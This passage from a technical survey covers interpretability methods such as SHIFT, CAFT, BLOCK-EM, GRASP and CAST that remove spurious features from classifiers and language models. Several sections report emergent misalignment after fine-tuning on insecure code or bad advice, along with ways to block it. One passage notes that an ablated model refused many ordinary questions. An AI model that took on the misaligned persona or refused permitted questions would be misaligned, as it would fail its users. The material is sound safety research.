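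SHIFT did at least as well as the feature skyline, even though the skyline used gender labels and the balanced set to choose its latents. The gap in worst-group accuracy (76.0% against 62.9%) may not show that human judgement did better, because the skyline's figures are inconsistent. If one reversed group scored 62.9% and the two averaged 84.2%, the other would have scored 105.5%. At least one of the skyline's figures must be wrong or come from a different sample. Profession accuracy is the safer comparison, and both methods scored 88.5% on it.

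The neuron skyline is more informative. It had the same unfair advantage but scored only 52.3% on the reversed groups, because the neurons that contribute most to predicting gender also help to predict profession. The choice of latents matters too, since ablating 55 at random in a later version of the experiment left all three scores within 0.1 points of the original.

### What refitting adds

As in the two-coordinate example, refitting can correct both weights on profession that are too small and outputs that ablation has shifted toward one profession. Correcting the shift seems to account for a good part of the 13-point gain in worst-group accuracy. After ablation, the worst group scored 76.0%, so the other reversed group must have scored about 93.0%. After refitting, they scored 89.0% and about 93.2%. A shifted threshold would explain why only one group had much to gain, since remaining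 reliance on gender alone should have lowered accuracy in both.

The later version of the experiment, which used Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, shows this more clearly. The researchers found 46 influential latents and ablated the 43 they judged irrelevant. Ablation cut gender accuracy from 81.9% to 51.5%, so the output barely depended on gender. But profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and accuracy for the worst group was 50.0%. By the same arithmetic, the other reversed group was at about 99%. Since the classifier was almost ignoring gender, this gap means it was assigning too many people the same profession. Refitting raised profession accuracy to 95.0% and the worst group to 92.9%, compared with 95.0% and 93.1% for that model's oracle. Most of the information about profession was therefore still there after ablation, but the classifier needed new weights and a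 new threshold to use it.

(The original Gemma classifier was not a typical one. Several layers worked equally well on the biased data, and the researchers used the balanced set to pick the layer with the worst bias, so that there would be more to correct.)

Refitting can help only if the ablation has removed nearly all of the gender signal. Any remaining signal still predicts the training labels, so refitting can put weight back on it. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a dictionary cut to an eighth of its width left worst-group accuracy at 57.1% even after refitting.

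### The remaining difference from balanced data

On Pythia-70M, the refitted classifier has almost the same overall accuracy as the oracle, but its worst-group accuracy is 2.9 points lower. Its errors still fall unevenly, with 95.1% accuracy on the matching groups and 91.1% on the reversed ones. That gap is 4 points, down from the original 74.8. The oracle scores 1.2 points higher on the reversed groups than on the matching ones.

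The remaining gender signal could come from weak gender latents below the threshold or from the autoencoders' error terms. Some of the 12 latents the researchers kept might also respond more strongly to the way biographies of female nurses are written. The results have no error bars, so part of the difference could be noise.

The larger difficulty for someone using SHIFT in practice is that they can't detect a gap like this without biographies of male nurses and female professors. SHIFT doesn't need such disambiguating data to remove the shortcut, but Marks and colleagues needed it to measure how well the removal had worked.

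Still, about 91% accuracy on two groups that never appeared in the training data is a strong result. It also shows that the absence of male nurses was not a serious gap here, because the women's biographies contained the words needed to recognize most of the men.

### Deleting the gendered words

A 2025 replication confirmed that SHIFT removes the bias but found the task too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are needed. Ten of the 55 ablated latents belong to the dictionary for the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the model has processed any context. Ablating only those ten gave most of the improvement. The replication also tested a method without autoencoders, which trained a new classifier on the biographies after deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs."

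| What is removed | Layer the classifier reads | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 latents | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 embedding latents | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The other 45 latents | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 latents, then refitted | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words in the text | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words in the text | 4 | 86.5 | not reported |

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar split in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. In their run, profession accuracy was 88% when they ablated latents throughout the model, 86% when they ablated only the embedding latents, and 84% when they ablated only the later ones.

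The way the classifier reads a biography explains why individual words matter so much. It sees only the average of the activations over all the words. At the embedding layer, for a biography of $T$ words with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_T$ and classifier weights $w$,

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e_t.$$

Each word adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever surrounds it. "She" shifts the output toward nurse and "dissertation" shifts it toward professor, so deleting "she" removes its effect. Deeper layers mix in context, so the equation describes the classifier less well there, but evidently well enough for this task. The replication also trained a usable classifier directly on the embeddings of another model. With the gendered words deleted, it reached 92.7% after training on biased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on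 balanced data with the words left in (for one random seed).

Deleting words from the training text is a form of data repair, so this is a direct comparison between repair and ablation, and the two performed equally well. The repair required only a short list of words, with no labels, autoencoder or examples of male nurses. The classifier could in principle have used the first names left in the text to recover gender, but it did little of this.

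The result depends on the layer, however. Word deletion matched SHIFT with refitting when the classifier read layer 1, but fell 6.6 points short at layer 4, where SHIFT worked. This may be because by layer 4 the model has inferred gender from names and other clues and spread that information across the remaining words. The original researchers chose layer 4 by tuning on biased data alone, so someone without a balanced set might not have known to use layer 1.

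### What the test still supports

One reply to the replication accepted the criticism and distinguished between testing whether the method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler methods. The method worked as intended here, though it could have failed, for example if the ablation had left enough gender information for the refitted classifier to learn the shortcut again. It does not beat simpler methods on this task.

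One defence of SHIFT is that it might work on subtler shortcuts where deleting words would fail, but the reply was cautious about this. If SHIFT worked here only because ablating the latents amounts to deleting the words, it could fail on those shortcuts too. The results without embedding latents are some evidence against that explanation, since 84% is far above the original 61.9%. But the worst group reached only 58.5% in those results, and the reply called the evidence very weak.

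According to the reply, SHIFT can still reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected. Deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem, but a person using SHIFT can discover the pronouns by inspecting the features the classifier relies on most.

This difference is real and probably the best argument for the method, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers had created the gender bias themselves and knew what they would find. On a task this simple, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier would probably have exposed the same shortcut. Latents would have a clearer advantage if the shortcut were something like flattery or a confident tone, which no short list of words captures. The replication proposed such tests, including removing irrelevant features from the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, to make the resulting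 language models less sycophantic.

A profession classifier has no legitimate use for gender, so zeroing every gender latent does it no harm, but a general language model still has to recognize which names usually belong to women. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tested whether ablating latents in Gemma-2-9B could reduce stereotypes without damaging that ability. Ablating latents chosen by their estimated effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model recognized names as well as before. In the same model, however, choosing latents this way increased overall bias on stereotypes about education, where choosing them by correlation worked better.

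### An automated removal score

Researchers now use the biography task mostly to compare autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score, called spurious correlation removal, on the reasoning that a better dictionary should let its user remove gender without disturbing profession. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after ablation and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept, the score is

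$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. The original SHIFT result on Pythia-70M would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$.

One version of the score replaces the human reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model receives the five passages that most activate a latent and the five words that the latent most promotes, then rates how closely the latent relates to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the model's ratings differed from theirs. After this, agreement between model and human, corrected for chance, was still only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the model tended to miss real connections.

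The other version, which doesn't need a judge, trains a second classifier to predict gender and ablates the latents that matter most to that classifier. The researchers found it fast and a good proxy for the version with a judge. Scores before and after filtering latents with the judge correlated at 0.81, so the judge adds little when ranking autoencoders. But this version requires specifying the shortcut in advance, so it cannot measure SHIFT's one clear advantage over word deletion.

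The standard autoencoder design, which uses a sparsity penalty, scored worse than two newer ones, TopK and JumpReLU. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, while JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed. On Pythia-70M, ablating latents from a single TopK autoencoder at layer 4 gave 90% profession accuracy, against 88% for 16 standard autoencoders, so one good autoencoder can evidently replace many weaker ones. Because few datasets have a suitable pair of labels, the researchers also built a second score, targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether classifiers for other classes still work after the latents for one class are ablated.

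On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on the biased biographies of professors and nurses relied mostly on profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender, so removing gender could not improve them much. The researchers therefore reversed the experiment and ablated profession latents, which raised the classifier's accuracy on gender to 83%. This is a reasonable way to test a dictionary, but it doesn't remove a harmful bias.

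The strength of the shortcut also depended on the training settings. With a large batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update), the Gemma classifier's gender accuracy was below 55%, so it had hardly learned the shortcut. The researchers reduced the batch size so that the autoencoders would have a shortcut to remove. An ordinary training setting had therefore already prevented most of the bias that SHIFT is meant to remove, although nobody could have seen this from the biased data alone.

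The removal score later became part of SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it on the biographies to test combinations of autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) used it to compare a new training method with the standard one. The new method did better at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it did slightly worse when few latents were active and better when more were.

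Small differences of this kind may not mean much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared the score with ground-truth measures of autoencoder quality. The correlation was 0.90 on one variant of the test model and −0.10 on another, equally reasonable one. Raising the classifier's batch size from 16 to 64 also weakened the agreement substantially, which fits the earlier finding that batch size affects how much of the shortcut the classifier learns. The score is also computed without refitting. As the Gemma-2-2B results showed, ablation can remove nearly all dependence on gender and still leave accuracy low because the threshold has moved. That would lower the dictionary's score, although refitting corrects the problem.

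### A faster way to find the latents

SHIFT's ranking step is slow on large models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso. It takes the latents from one layer, averages each over the words of a biography to get a vector $z$, and fits a linear classifier to them with a penalty on the size of the weights:

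$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \mathcal{L}\big(y, A^\top z\big) + \lambda \|A\|_1.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which drives most weights to zero or close to it. A person examines the latents with the largest weights, identifies the ones about gender, and sets those latents to zero. As with SHIFT, refitting the classifier afterwards is optional.

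CircuitLasso can rank latents by regression weights because the regression is itself the classifier. Latent $i$ contributes exactly $\hat{A}_i z_i$ to the output, and zeroing it removes exactly that contribution. By contrast, a linear probe can be a poor guide to what an ablation will do inside a language model. The regression classifier differs from the original, however, because it uses only the latents and not the autoencoder's error term. Leaving out the error term excludes any gender information it contains, but also anything about profession that the dictionary missed.

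Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on three models. The figures below include refitting.

| Model and method | Latents selected | Runtime (seconds) | Profession (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT | 49 | 356.3 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso | 41 | 61.9 | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT | 65 | 476.8 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CircuitLasso | 55 | 72.5 | 95.1 | 92.9 |
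| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT | 71 | 1,056.0 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso | 59 | 125.2 | 96.9 | 91.5 |

CircuitLasso was about 6 times as fast on the smallest model and 8 times as fast on the largest. Its accuracy was about the same, and the researchers don't claim it was better. The SHIFT accuracies for Pythia-70M match the original ones to the decimal, although the number of latents differs, so the accuracies and runtimes may come from different runs.

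Refitting was again essential. Without it, CircuitLasso's worst-group accuracy was 75.8% on Pythia-70M, 50.5% on Gemma-2-2B and 69.8% on Gemma-2-9B, close to SHIFT's 76.0%, 43.7% and 67.9%.

The runtimes leave out the time a person spends reading latents, which is probably most of the work. At two minutes per latent, reading 49 of them takes more than an hour and a half. Reading eight fewer would save more time than the five minutes of computation saved on Pythia-70M. The saving in computation is more useful on larger models, and was already over 15 minutes on Gemma-2-9B.

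Concept bottleneck probing also caught up as the models grew. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7% on Pythia-70M, 86.8% on Gemma-2-2B and 91.5% on Gemma-2-9B, where it tied with CircuitLasso and slightly beat SHIFT (90.3%) and the oracle (90.5%). On the largest model, the biography task can no longer be used to distinguish a method that reads a model's internal features from one that relies on a list of relevant concepts.

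## Blocking concepts while a language model is fine-tuned

SHIFT leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it cannot help with emergent misalignment, which develops because fine-tuning changes those weights. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which blocks the unwanted concept inside the model during fine-tuning. CAFT removes the block afterwards, whereas SHIFT keeps its latents at zero for as long as the classifier is in use.

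### The procedure

1. Find directions in the activations that carry the unwanted concept. They can be principal components or the directions of SAE latents, and a person decides which ones to block.
2. Convert the chosen directions into perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space, and make these the columns of a matrix $V$. Latents often overlap, so their directions usually need this step.
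3. Fine-tune on the original data. On every forward pass, replace the activation $h$ at each treated layer with $h' = h - VV^\top h$.
4. Stop making the replacement, and evaluate and use the model normally.

### Why training gains nothing from the blocked directions

Write $P = I - VV^\top$, so that $h' = Ph$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches $h$ is

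$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = P^\top g = Pg, \qquad V^\top Pg = (V^\top - V^\top V V^\top)\,g = 0,$$

because $V^\top V = I$. The projection therefore acts twice. It removes the concept from the activation on the way forward, and it removes the same directions from the training signal on the way back.

Suppose $W$ is the last weight matrix that adds to $h$, contributing $Wa$ for some input $a$. Its gradient is $(Pg)a^\top$, whose columns are all perpendicular to $V$. Increasing the component of $Wa$ along $V$ would not change the loss, so the gradient does not encourage it.

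For example, if the single blocked direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $h = (2, 1)$, then $v \cdot h = 2$, and the model continues with $h' = (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. If the gradient at $h'$ is $(1, 0)$, the gradient at $h$ is $(0.64, -0.48)$, which has no component along $v$.

A similar argument applies to the weights that take the activation as input. If a matrix $M$ has input $h'$ and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output, the gradient for $M$ is $\delta h'^\top$. Since $h'^\top V = 0$, training does not change $M$'s response to the blocked directions. (This is only approximately true in a real transformer, because each layer rescales the activation before using it.) When the block is removed, the model therefore responds to the concept much as it did before fine-tuning, including any bias it already had, like the old gender weight of 0.4 in the two-feature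 example. CAFT can keep fine-tuning from adding a bias, but it does not remove one learned in pretraining.

The guarantee has two other gaps. First, it covers only what arrives at the treated layer, so writing along $V$ in a much earlier layer can still lower the loss if the layers in between turn that signal into something else. Second, the usual optimizers do not follow the gradient exactly. Adam scales each coordinate separately, and its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's coordinates. In the example, the step would be proportional to $(-1, 1)$, which has a component of 0.2 along $v$. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out the same problem for their own method, which projects weight updates. While CAFT's block is on, the loss neither rewards nor corrects this leakage.

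### Why one treated layer is not enough

If CAFT treats only layer $\ell$, the next layer adds its own output to the residual stream, giving

$$h_{\ell+1} = Ph_\ell + F(Ph_\ell),$$

where $F$ is whatever that layer computes. The first term contains nothing along $V$, but the second can. No projection acts on $h_{\ell+1}$, so the weights in $F$ receive the full gradient, including the part along $V$. If the concept helps to fit the data, training can teach $F$ to put it back. In the insecure-code data this would take very little, because every example comes with the same malicious persona and $F$ could simply add a constant amount of it. One remedy is to project at many layers. Another is to freeze all the layers after the treated one.

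Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried freezing with a related method. They do not project anything out. They add a penalty to the training loss when selected latents move in the direction associated with misalignment:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big].$$

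Here $z_k$ is the strength of latent $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. $K^+$ holds the latents that get stronger as the model becomes misaligned, $K^-$ holds those that get weaker, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If a latent in $K^+$ has strength 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the model being trained, the penalty is $0.25\lambda$. There is no penalty if its strength stays at or below 1.0, so the model can still use the latent as much as it did before.

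They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on deliberately bad financial advice and penalized 20 latents at layer 20 of 32. To choose them, they first trained a misaligned model and looked for latents whose strength had changed. They kept the ones that made the original model worse when added to its activations and made the misaligned model better when subtracted. This causal test mattered, since penalizing random latents gave little of the benefit and penalizing those that had changed most gave only part of it.

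Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$ the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. The penalty at layer 20 has no effect on the weights of later layers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with layers 21–32 frozen. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its usual level. The misalignment rate is about the same with and without freezing, so the main benefit was fewer incoherent answers. Later layers can undo a block in principle, but in this short run they don't seem to have restored much of the misalignment. (Longer training did bring it back, even with those layers frozen.)

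Blocking the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the model was trained on other data, such as bad legal advice and vulnerable code. On average over six datasets, blocking with $\lambda = 13{,}000$ cut misalignment by 93%, but it raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the trained task by 4.1%. Developers may therefore need to find such latents only once for each model, which would make blocking much less work to apply.

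### CAFT on insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list these results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on insecure code:

| Procedure | Misaligned answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with SAE latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |

The task score is how often the model writes vulnerable code on 1,000 held-out coding prompts. The model is fine-tuned to write such code, so a high score means it learned its task. It scored 39.9% before fine-tuning. Taken at face value, the results show that CAFT with principal components cut misalignment by seven-eighths and kept 83% of the increase in task score from fine-tuning. CAFT with latents kept 88% of the increase but cut misalignment by only 40%.

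The researchers probably copied the two CAFT rows from the original paper, though they don't say so. They credit both rows to Casademunt's group, give no training settings for them, and say the experiment allows comparison with published results. They also leave both rows blank in a second misalignment column that they fill in for every method they ran themselves.

If the figures were copied, the rows may come from different training runs and judges, and a gap of two or three points in the task score means little. The blank column uses a looser measure that does not filter out incoherent answers. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.1% on it, but there is no figure for CAFT.

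Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe the original result with principal components as a roughly tenfold reduction in misalignment on the same coding model and about a sixfold reduction on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. They also tested their own version on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the general model from the same family as the coding model. During fine-tuning, they blocked a single direction in a band of late layers, then removed the block before testing. They had taken this direction from the misaligned behavior of an earlier fine-tuned model. Averaged over three training seeds with 800 answers each, the misalignment rate was 5.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.0% with a random direction blocked, and 1.2% with the chosen direction blocked.

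This is the best evidence for the method in these papers. The random control rules out the possibility that any interference with training would have worked, and the block was off when the researchers measured its effect. It is less clear how much the block impaired learning of the task. The model with the persona direction blocked wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, against 10.4% for the random control, and Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the skill survived. But they also report 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. If all three numbers come from the same evaluation, blocking any direction, even a random one, kept the model from learning most of what it was supposed to learn.

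They also investigated why fine-tuning moves the model toward the persona. Before fine-tuning, they nudged the model's activations along the persona direction and recorded how the loss on the insecure code changed. The slope was −0.52, so moving toward the persona made the training examples easier to predict. A random direction had a slope of about zero. On this explanation, CAFT works because it blocks this way of lowering the loss, so training has to fit the code some other way. However, the slope on secure code was −0.37, so much of the effect is unrelated to vulnerabilities. The explanation also does not hold for every dataset, since steering a model away from such a direction while it trained on openly harmful medical advice increased its misalignment.

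Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, object that CAFT needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret its features. The objection applies to the version that uses autoencoder latents, but the version that uses principal components needs no autoencoder, and Drake and Eberstadt's single direction needed no search through features. Schreiber and Goldstein's point about scale is harder to answer. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The original tests of CAFT covered two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters, and it is untested at the sizes where, by their measure, misalignment appears most consistently.

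Their own remedy is to stop training early. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and picked the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. The chosen checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs that became misaligned. They accept that CAFT achieves a better trade-off on its two models. But early stopping is much simpler, so anyone considering CAFT should probably try it first. It depends on a test that can detect the misalignment, and a small increase could be judged not significant.

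### Suppressing documentation habits in clinical notes

The biography and insecure-code experiments used data that researchers had built to contain a shortcut. CAST, which Mu and Chen built to predict deaths from hospital notes, deals with artifacts that no one added deliberately. It uses 49,832 discharge notes from 39,705 intensive-care patients. About 1,830 of the notes belong to patients who died within 30 days of leaving the hospital.

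CAST freezes a clinical language model up to some layer, applies zero ablation to all the artifact latents there, and trains the layers above it together with a classifier. It leaves the autoencoder's error term unchanged, so the classifier still receives any clinical information and any artifacts that the dictionary missed. Unlike CAFT, CAST keeps the ablation in place after training, so the upper layers always receive the kind of activations they were trained on.

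Mu and Chen used two language models, ClinicalBERT, which reads up to 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which reads up to 4,096. Both process longer notes in overlapping pieces. They intervened at layer 8 or layer 11, using either a TopK autoencoder or a Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For one baseline, they trained the same upper layers without subtracting anything. For another, they repaired the data by deleting the identified artifacts from the text before fine-tuning.

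The first number in each table cell is the AUC. The second is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more informative when deaths are rare. Random guessing would score about 0.036 on the second measure.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 / 0.231 | 0.855 / 0.245 | 0.858 / 0.246 | 0.838 / 0.246 |
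| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 / 0.209 | 0.823 / 0.185 | 0.843 / 0.236 | 0.842 / 0.236 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 / 0.265 | 0.857 / 0.265 | 0.874 / 0.270 | 0.864 / 0.251 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 / 0.243 | 0.837 / 0.230 | 0.852 / 0.236 | 0.853 / 0.252 |

CAST usually beat ordinary fine-tuning, but not by much. Its AUC was higher in five of the eight comparisons. Four of those gains were statistically significant, but none of the gains in the second measure were. With Longformer at layer 8, both versions of CAST had a lower AUC than ordinary fine-tuning. With Longformer at layer 11, the Matryoshka version was significantly worse on both measures. At layer 4, which the researchers tested separately, TopK had a higher F1 score than Matryoshka with ClinicalBERT (0.306 against 0.231) but a lower one with Longformer (0.243 against 0.303). There is no obvious rule for choosing the autoencoder in advance.

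CAST's most consistent benefit was in the predicted probabilities, which were significantly closer to the true death rates in seven of the eight comparisons. This also explains some of its most impressive F1 scores. With Longformer at layer 11, TopK raised F1 from 0.176 to 0.279 when a predicted risk above 50% counted as a predicted death. When the researchers chose the best threshold for each model on validation data, TopK raised F1 only from 0.329 to 0.341. Better probabilities are useful to a doctor, but CAST's were still poor. Even the best-calibrated CAST model in the main comparison was off by 13 percentage points on average, in a population where fewer than 4% of patients died.

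Deleting the artifacts from the text worked about as well as CAST in one setting, ClinicalBERT at layer 11. Deletion scored 0.855 and 0.245 on the two measures there, and CAST scored 0.858 and 0.246. In the other three settings, deletion gave a lower AUC than ordinary fine-tuning, and CAST with TopK beat deletion on both measures. These results favor ablation, but Mu and Chen did not test whether the differences from deletion were significant, and they trained every model with a single random seed. The deletion baseline also scored either 0.855 or 0.823 on ClinicalBERT depending only on how many layers they trained, a difference larger than any of CAST's gains over ordinary fine-tuning.

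In ClinicalBERT at layer 11, blocking artifact latents improved the results, but blocking the same number of mortality-related latents made them worse, so the improvement came from removing artifacts specifically.

The larger problem is that these tests cannot measure the benefit CAST is meant to provide. Mu and Chen worry about documentation habits that predict death at one hospital but not at another. The test notes come from the same hospital as the training notes and share those habits, so a classifier that relies on them should score well. Removing them should lower its score if it has any effect, as happened with SHIFT on biographies that matched the training data. CAST's gains on these notes are therefore not evidence that it will work better at other hospitals.

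The researchers also tested their models on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, an older dataset with different templates and a different records system. The best CAST variant had a higher F1 than ordinary fine-tuning in every setting, by up to 0.11. In the setting with the largest gain, the AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.843. Both datasets come from the same medical center in Boston, and the autoencoders had been trained on 120,000 MIMIC-III notes. Mu and Chen acknowledge that CAST still needs to be tested in deployment elsewhere. The pneumonia network described earlier also looked accurate until Zech and colleagues tested it at a third hospital.

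### Ablation during training or at inference

Blocking a feature only at inference takes much less compute, because the model needs no further training. In the two-feature example, though, this gave an output of only 0.2 for a nurse, compared with 1 when the feature was blocked during training.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, reports a much larger difference. The study fine-tuned small language models on vulnerable code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". A model with 3 billion parameters then wrote vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% before fine-tuning and 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings. Enkhbayar identified four latents that were unusually active when a model wrote such code. Setting them to zero at inference left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same latents held at zero brought it down to 0%. (Enkhbayar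 also calls this CAFT, but expands it as "Circuit Ablation Fine-Tuning".)

Enkhbayar's explanation is that the fine-tuned model had spread the habit over many features, so others took over when four were missing. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Enkhbayar does not report what data the second round of fine-tuning used, and describes no comparison run that blocked random latents or blocked nothing. In another part of the study, fine-tuning on clean code alone brought the rate down to 10%. A rate of zero is also lower than the 16.7% of a model that was never trained on the flawed data, so the procedure must have done more than stop the model from learning the habit. The samples also seem to have been small, since all the rates in the main comparison are multiples of one-thirtieth.

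Gilligan-Lee and colleagues made a closer comparison by blocking the same direction either during fine-tuning or only at inference. They took the direction from the weights of a first fine-tune, as GRASP does, and chose 10 of the model's 28 layers. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on subtly wrong medical advice, and separately on politically right-leaning financial posts from Reddit.

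| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Blocked during training | Blocked at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical data: misaligned answers elsewhere (%) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Medical data: adherence to the trained style (0–5) | 2.28 | 2.85 | 1.18 |
| Reddit data: right-leaning score on other topics (0–1) | 0.473 | 0.459 | 0.416 |
| Reddit data: substance of financial advice (0–5) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

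Blocking at inference removed more of the unwanted behavior than blocking during training on both datasets, the opposite of Enkhbayar's result. On the medical data, however, the model blocked at inference refused 65 of 800 general questions and properly engaged with only a third of the medical ones, so part of the fall in misalignment came from its failure to answer. On the Reddit data, blocking at inference undid about 40% of the political drift, compared with about 10% for blocking during training, and the quality of the financial advice was similar.

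One likely reason is that the direction describes the change the first fine-tune made, so removing it at inference targets exactly what that model had learned. A second fine-tune with the direction blocked starts afresh and can learn the same slant along another direction or in one of the 18 untreated layers. The misalignment rates are also low enough that a few answers could change the comparison.

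Other results fall between these extremes. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice and then removed the persona direction at inference, which reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Inference-time ablation can therefore work even when fine-tuning has changed every weight in the model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their training penalty with steering at inference on six datasets, and the penalty removed more misalignment for the same loss of task performance.

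These experiments do not show that ablation works only during training. Ablating during training mainly helps by preserving task performance, because the model can learn to do the task without the blocked feature. If the task barely depends on that feature, as with the political slant, blocking it at inference may take fewer resources and work better. However, the block must stay in place whenever the model runs, and anyone who can modify the software can switch it off. A model trained with CAFT has ordinary weights and needs no block at inference.

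## Changing the weight update instead of the representation

CAFT stops a model from using a concept during training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this removes too much. They think the goal should be to keep fine-tuning from learning the false link that flawed data create between the task and some other factor. The factor itself may be useful. For example, a coding model that has to spot vulnerabilities probably needs some representation of what a malicious programmer would do.

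This argument is strongest against blocking at inference, which removes the concept permanently. CAFT restores the concept after training, but the model must then perform the task with a concept that was absent when it learned the task. In the two-feature example, lifting the block from the refitted classifier created this kind of mismatch and raised the female nurse's output from 1 to 1.8.

Gradient projection leaves the activations unchanged and removes from each weight update the part that would increase reliance on a chosen direction. In the two-feature example, this means holding $w_2$ at its starting value while $w_1$ trains. If both weights start at zero, the result is $(1, 0)$, the same as with ablation. But gradient projection preserves any reliance on the direction that the model already had, whether or not it was justified. If the model starts with a weight of 0.4 on $x_2$ and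 none on $x_1$, training stops at $w_1 = 0.2$, because $0.2 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1$ already fits every example. This is a good outcome if $x_2$ carries legitimate information, but if $x_2$ is gender, the model still outputs $-0.6$ for the male nurse.

### How GRASP works

GRASP (GRadient projection of Associated Spurious Patterns) takes its directions from a first LoRA fine-tune, as described earlier. For each weight matrix, these are the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of the change. The researchers then start a new LoRA fine-tune from the original model on the same data. At every step, they replace the gradient $g$ of each matrix with

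$$g' = g - (u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top.$$

The number $u^\top W v$ measures how strongly a matrix $W$ writes along $u$ when its input lies along $v$. Of all the updates that leave this number unchanged, $g'$ is the one closest to $g$. For example, let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. Then

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u^\top g\,v = 2, \qquad g' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1 \\ -0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

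The first column of $g'$ is perpendicular to $u$. The second column is unchanged and keeps its component of 0.6 along $u$, which CAFT would also have removed. Under GRASP, training can therefore still teach the matrix to write along $u$ in response to other inputs, or to respond to $v$ in other ways. GRASP holds only one number per matrix fixed, or 196 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (seven matrices in each of 28 layers) and 448 in one with 32 billion.

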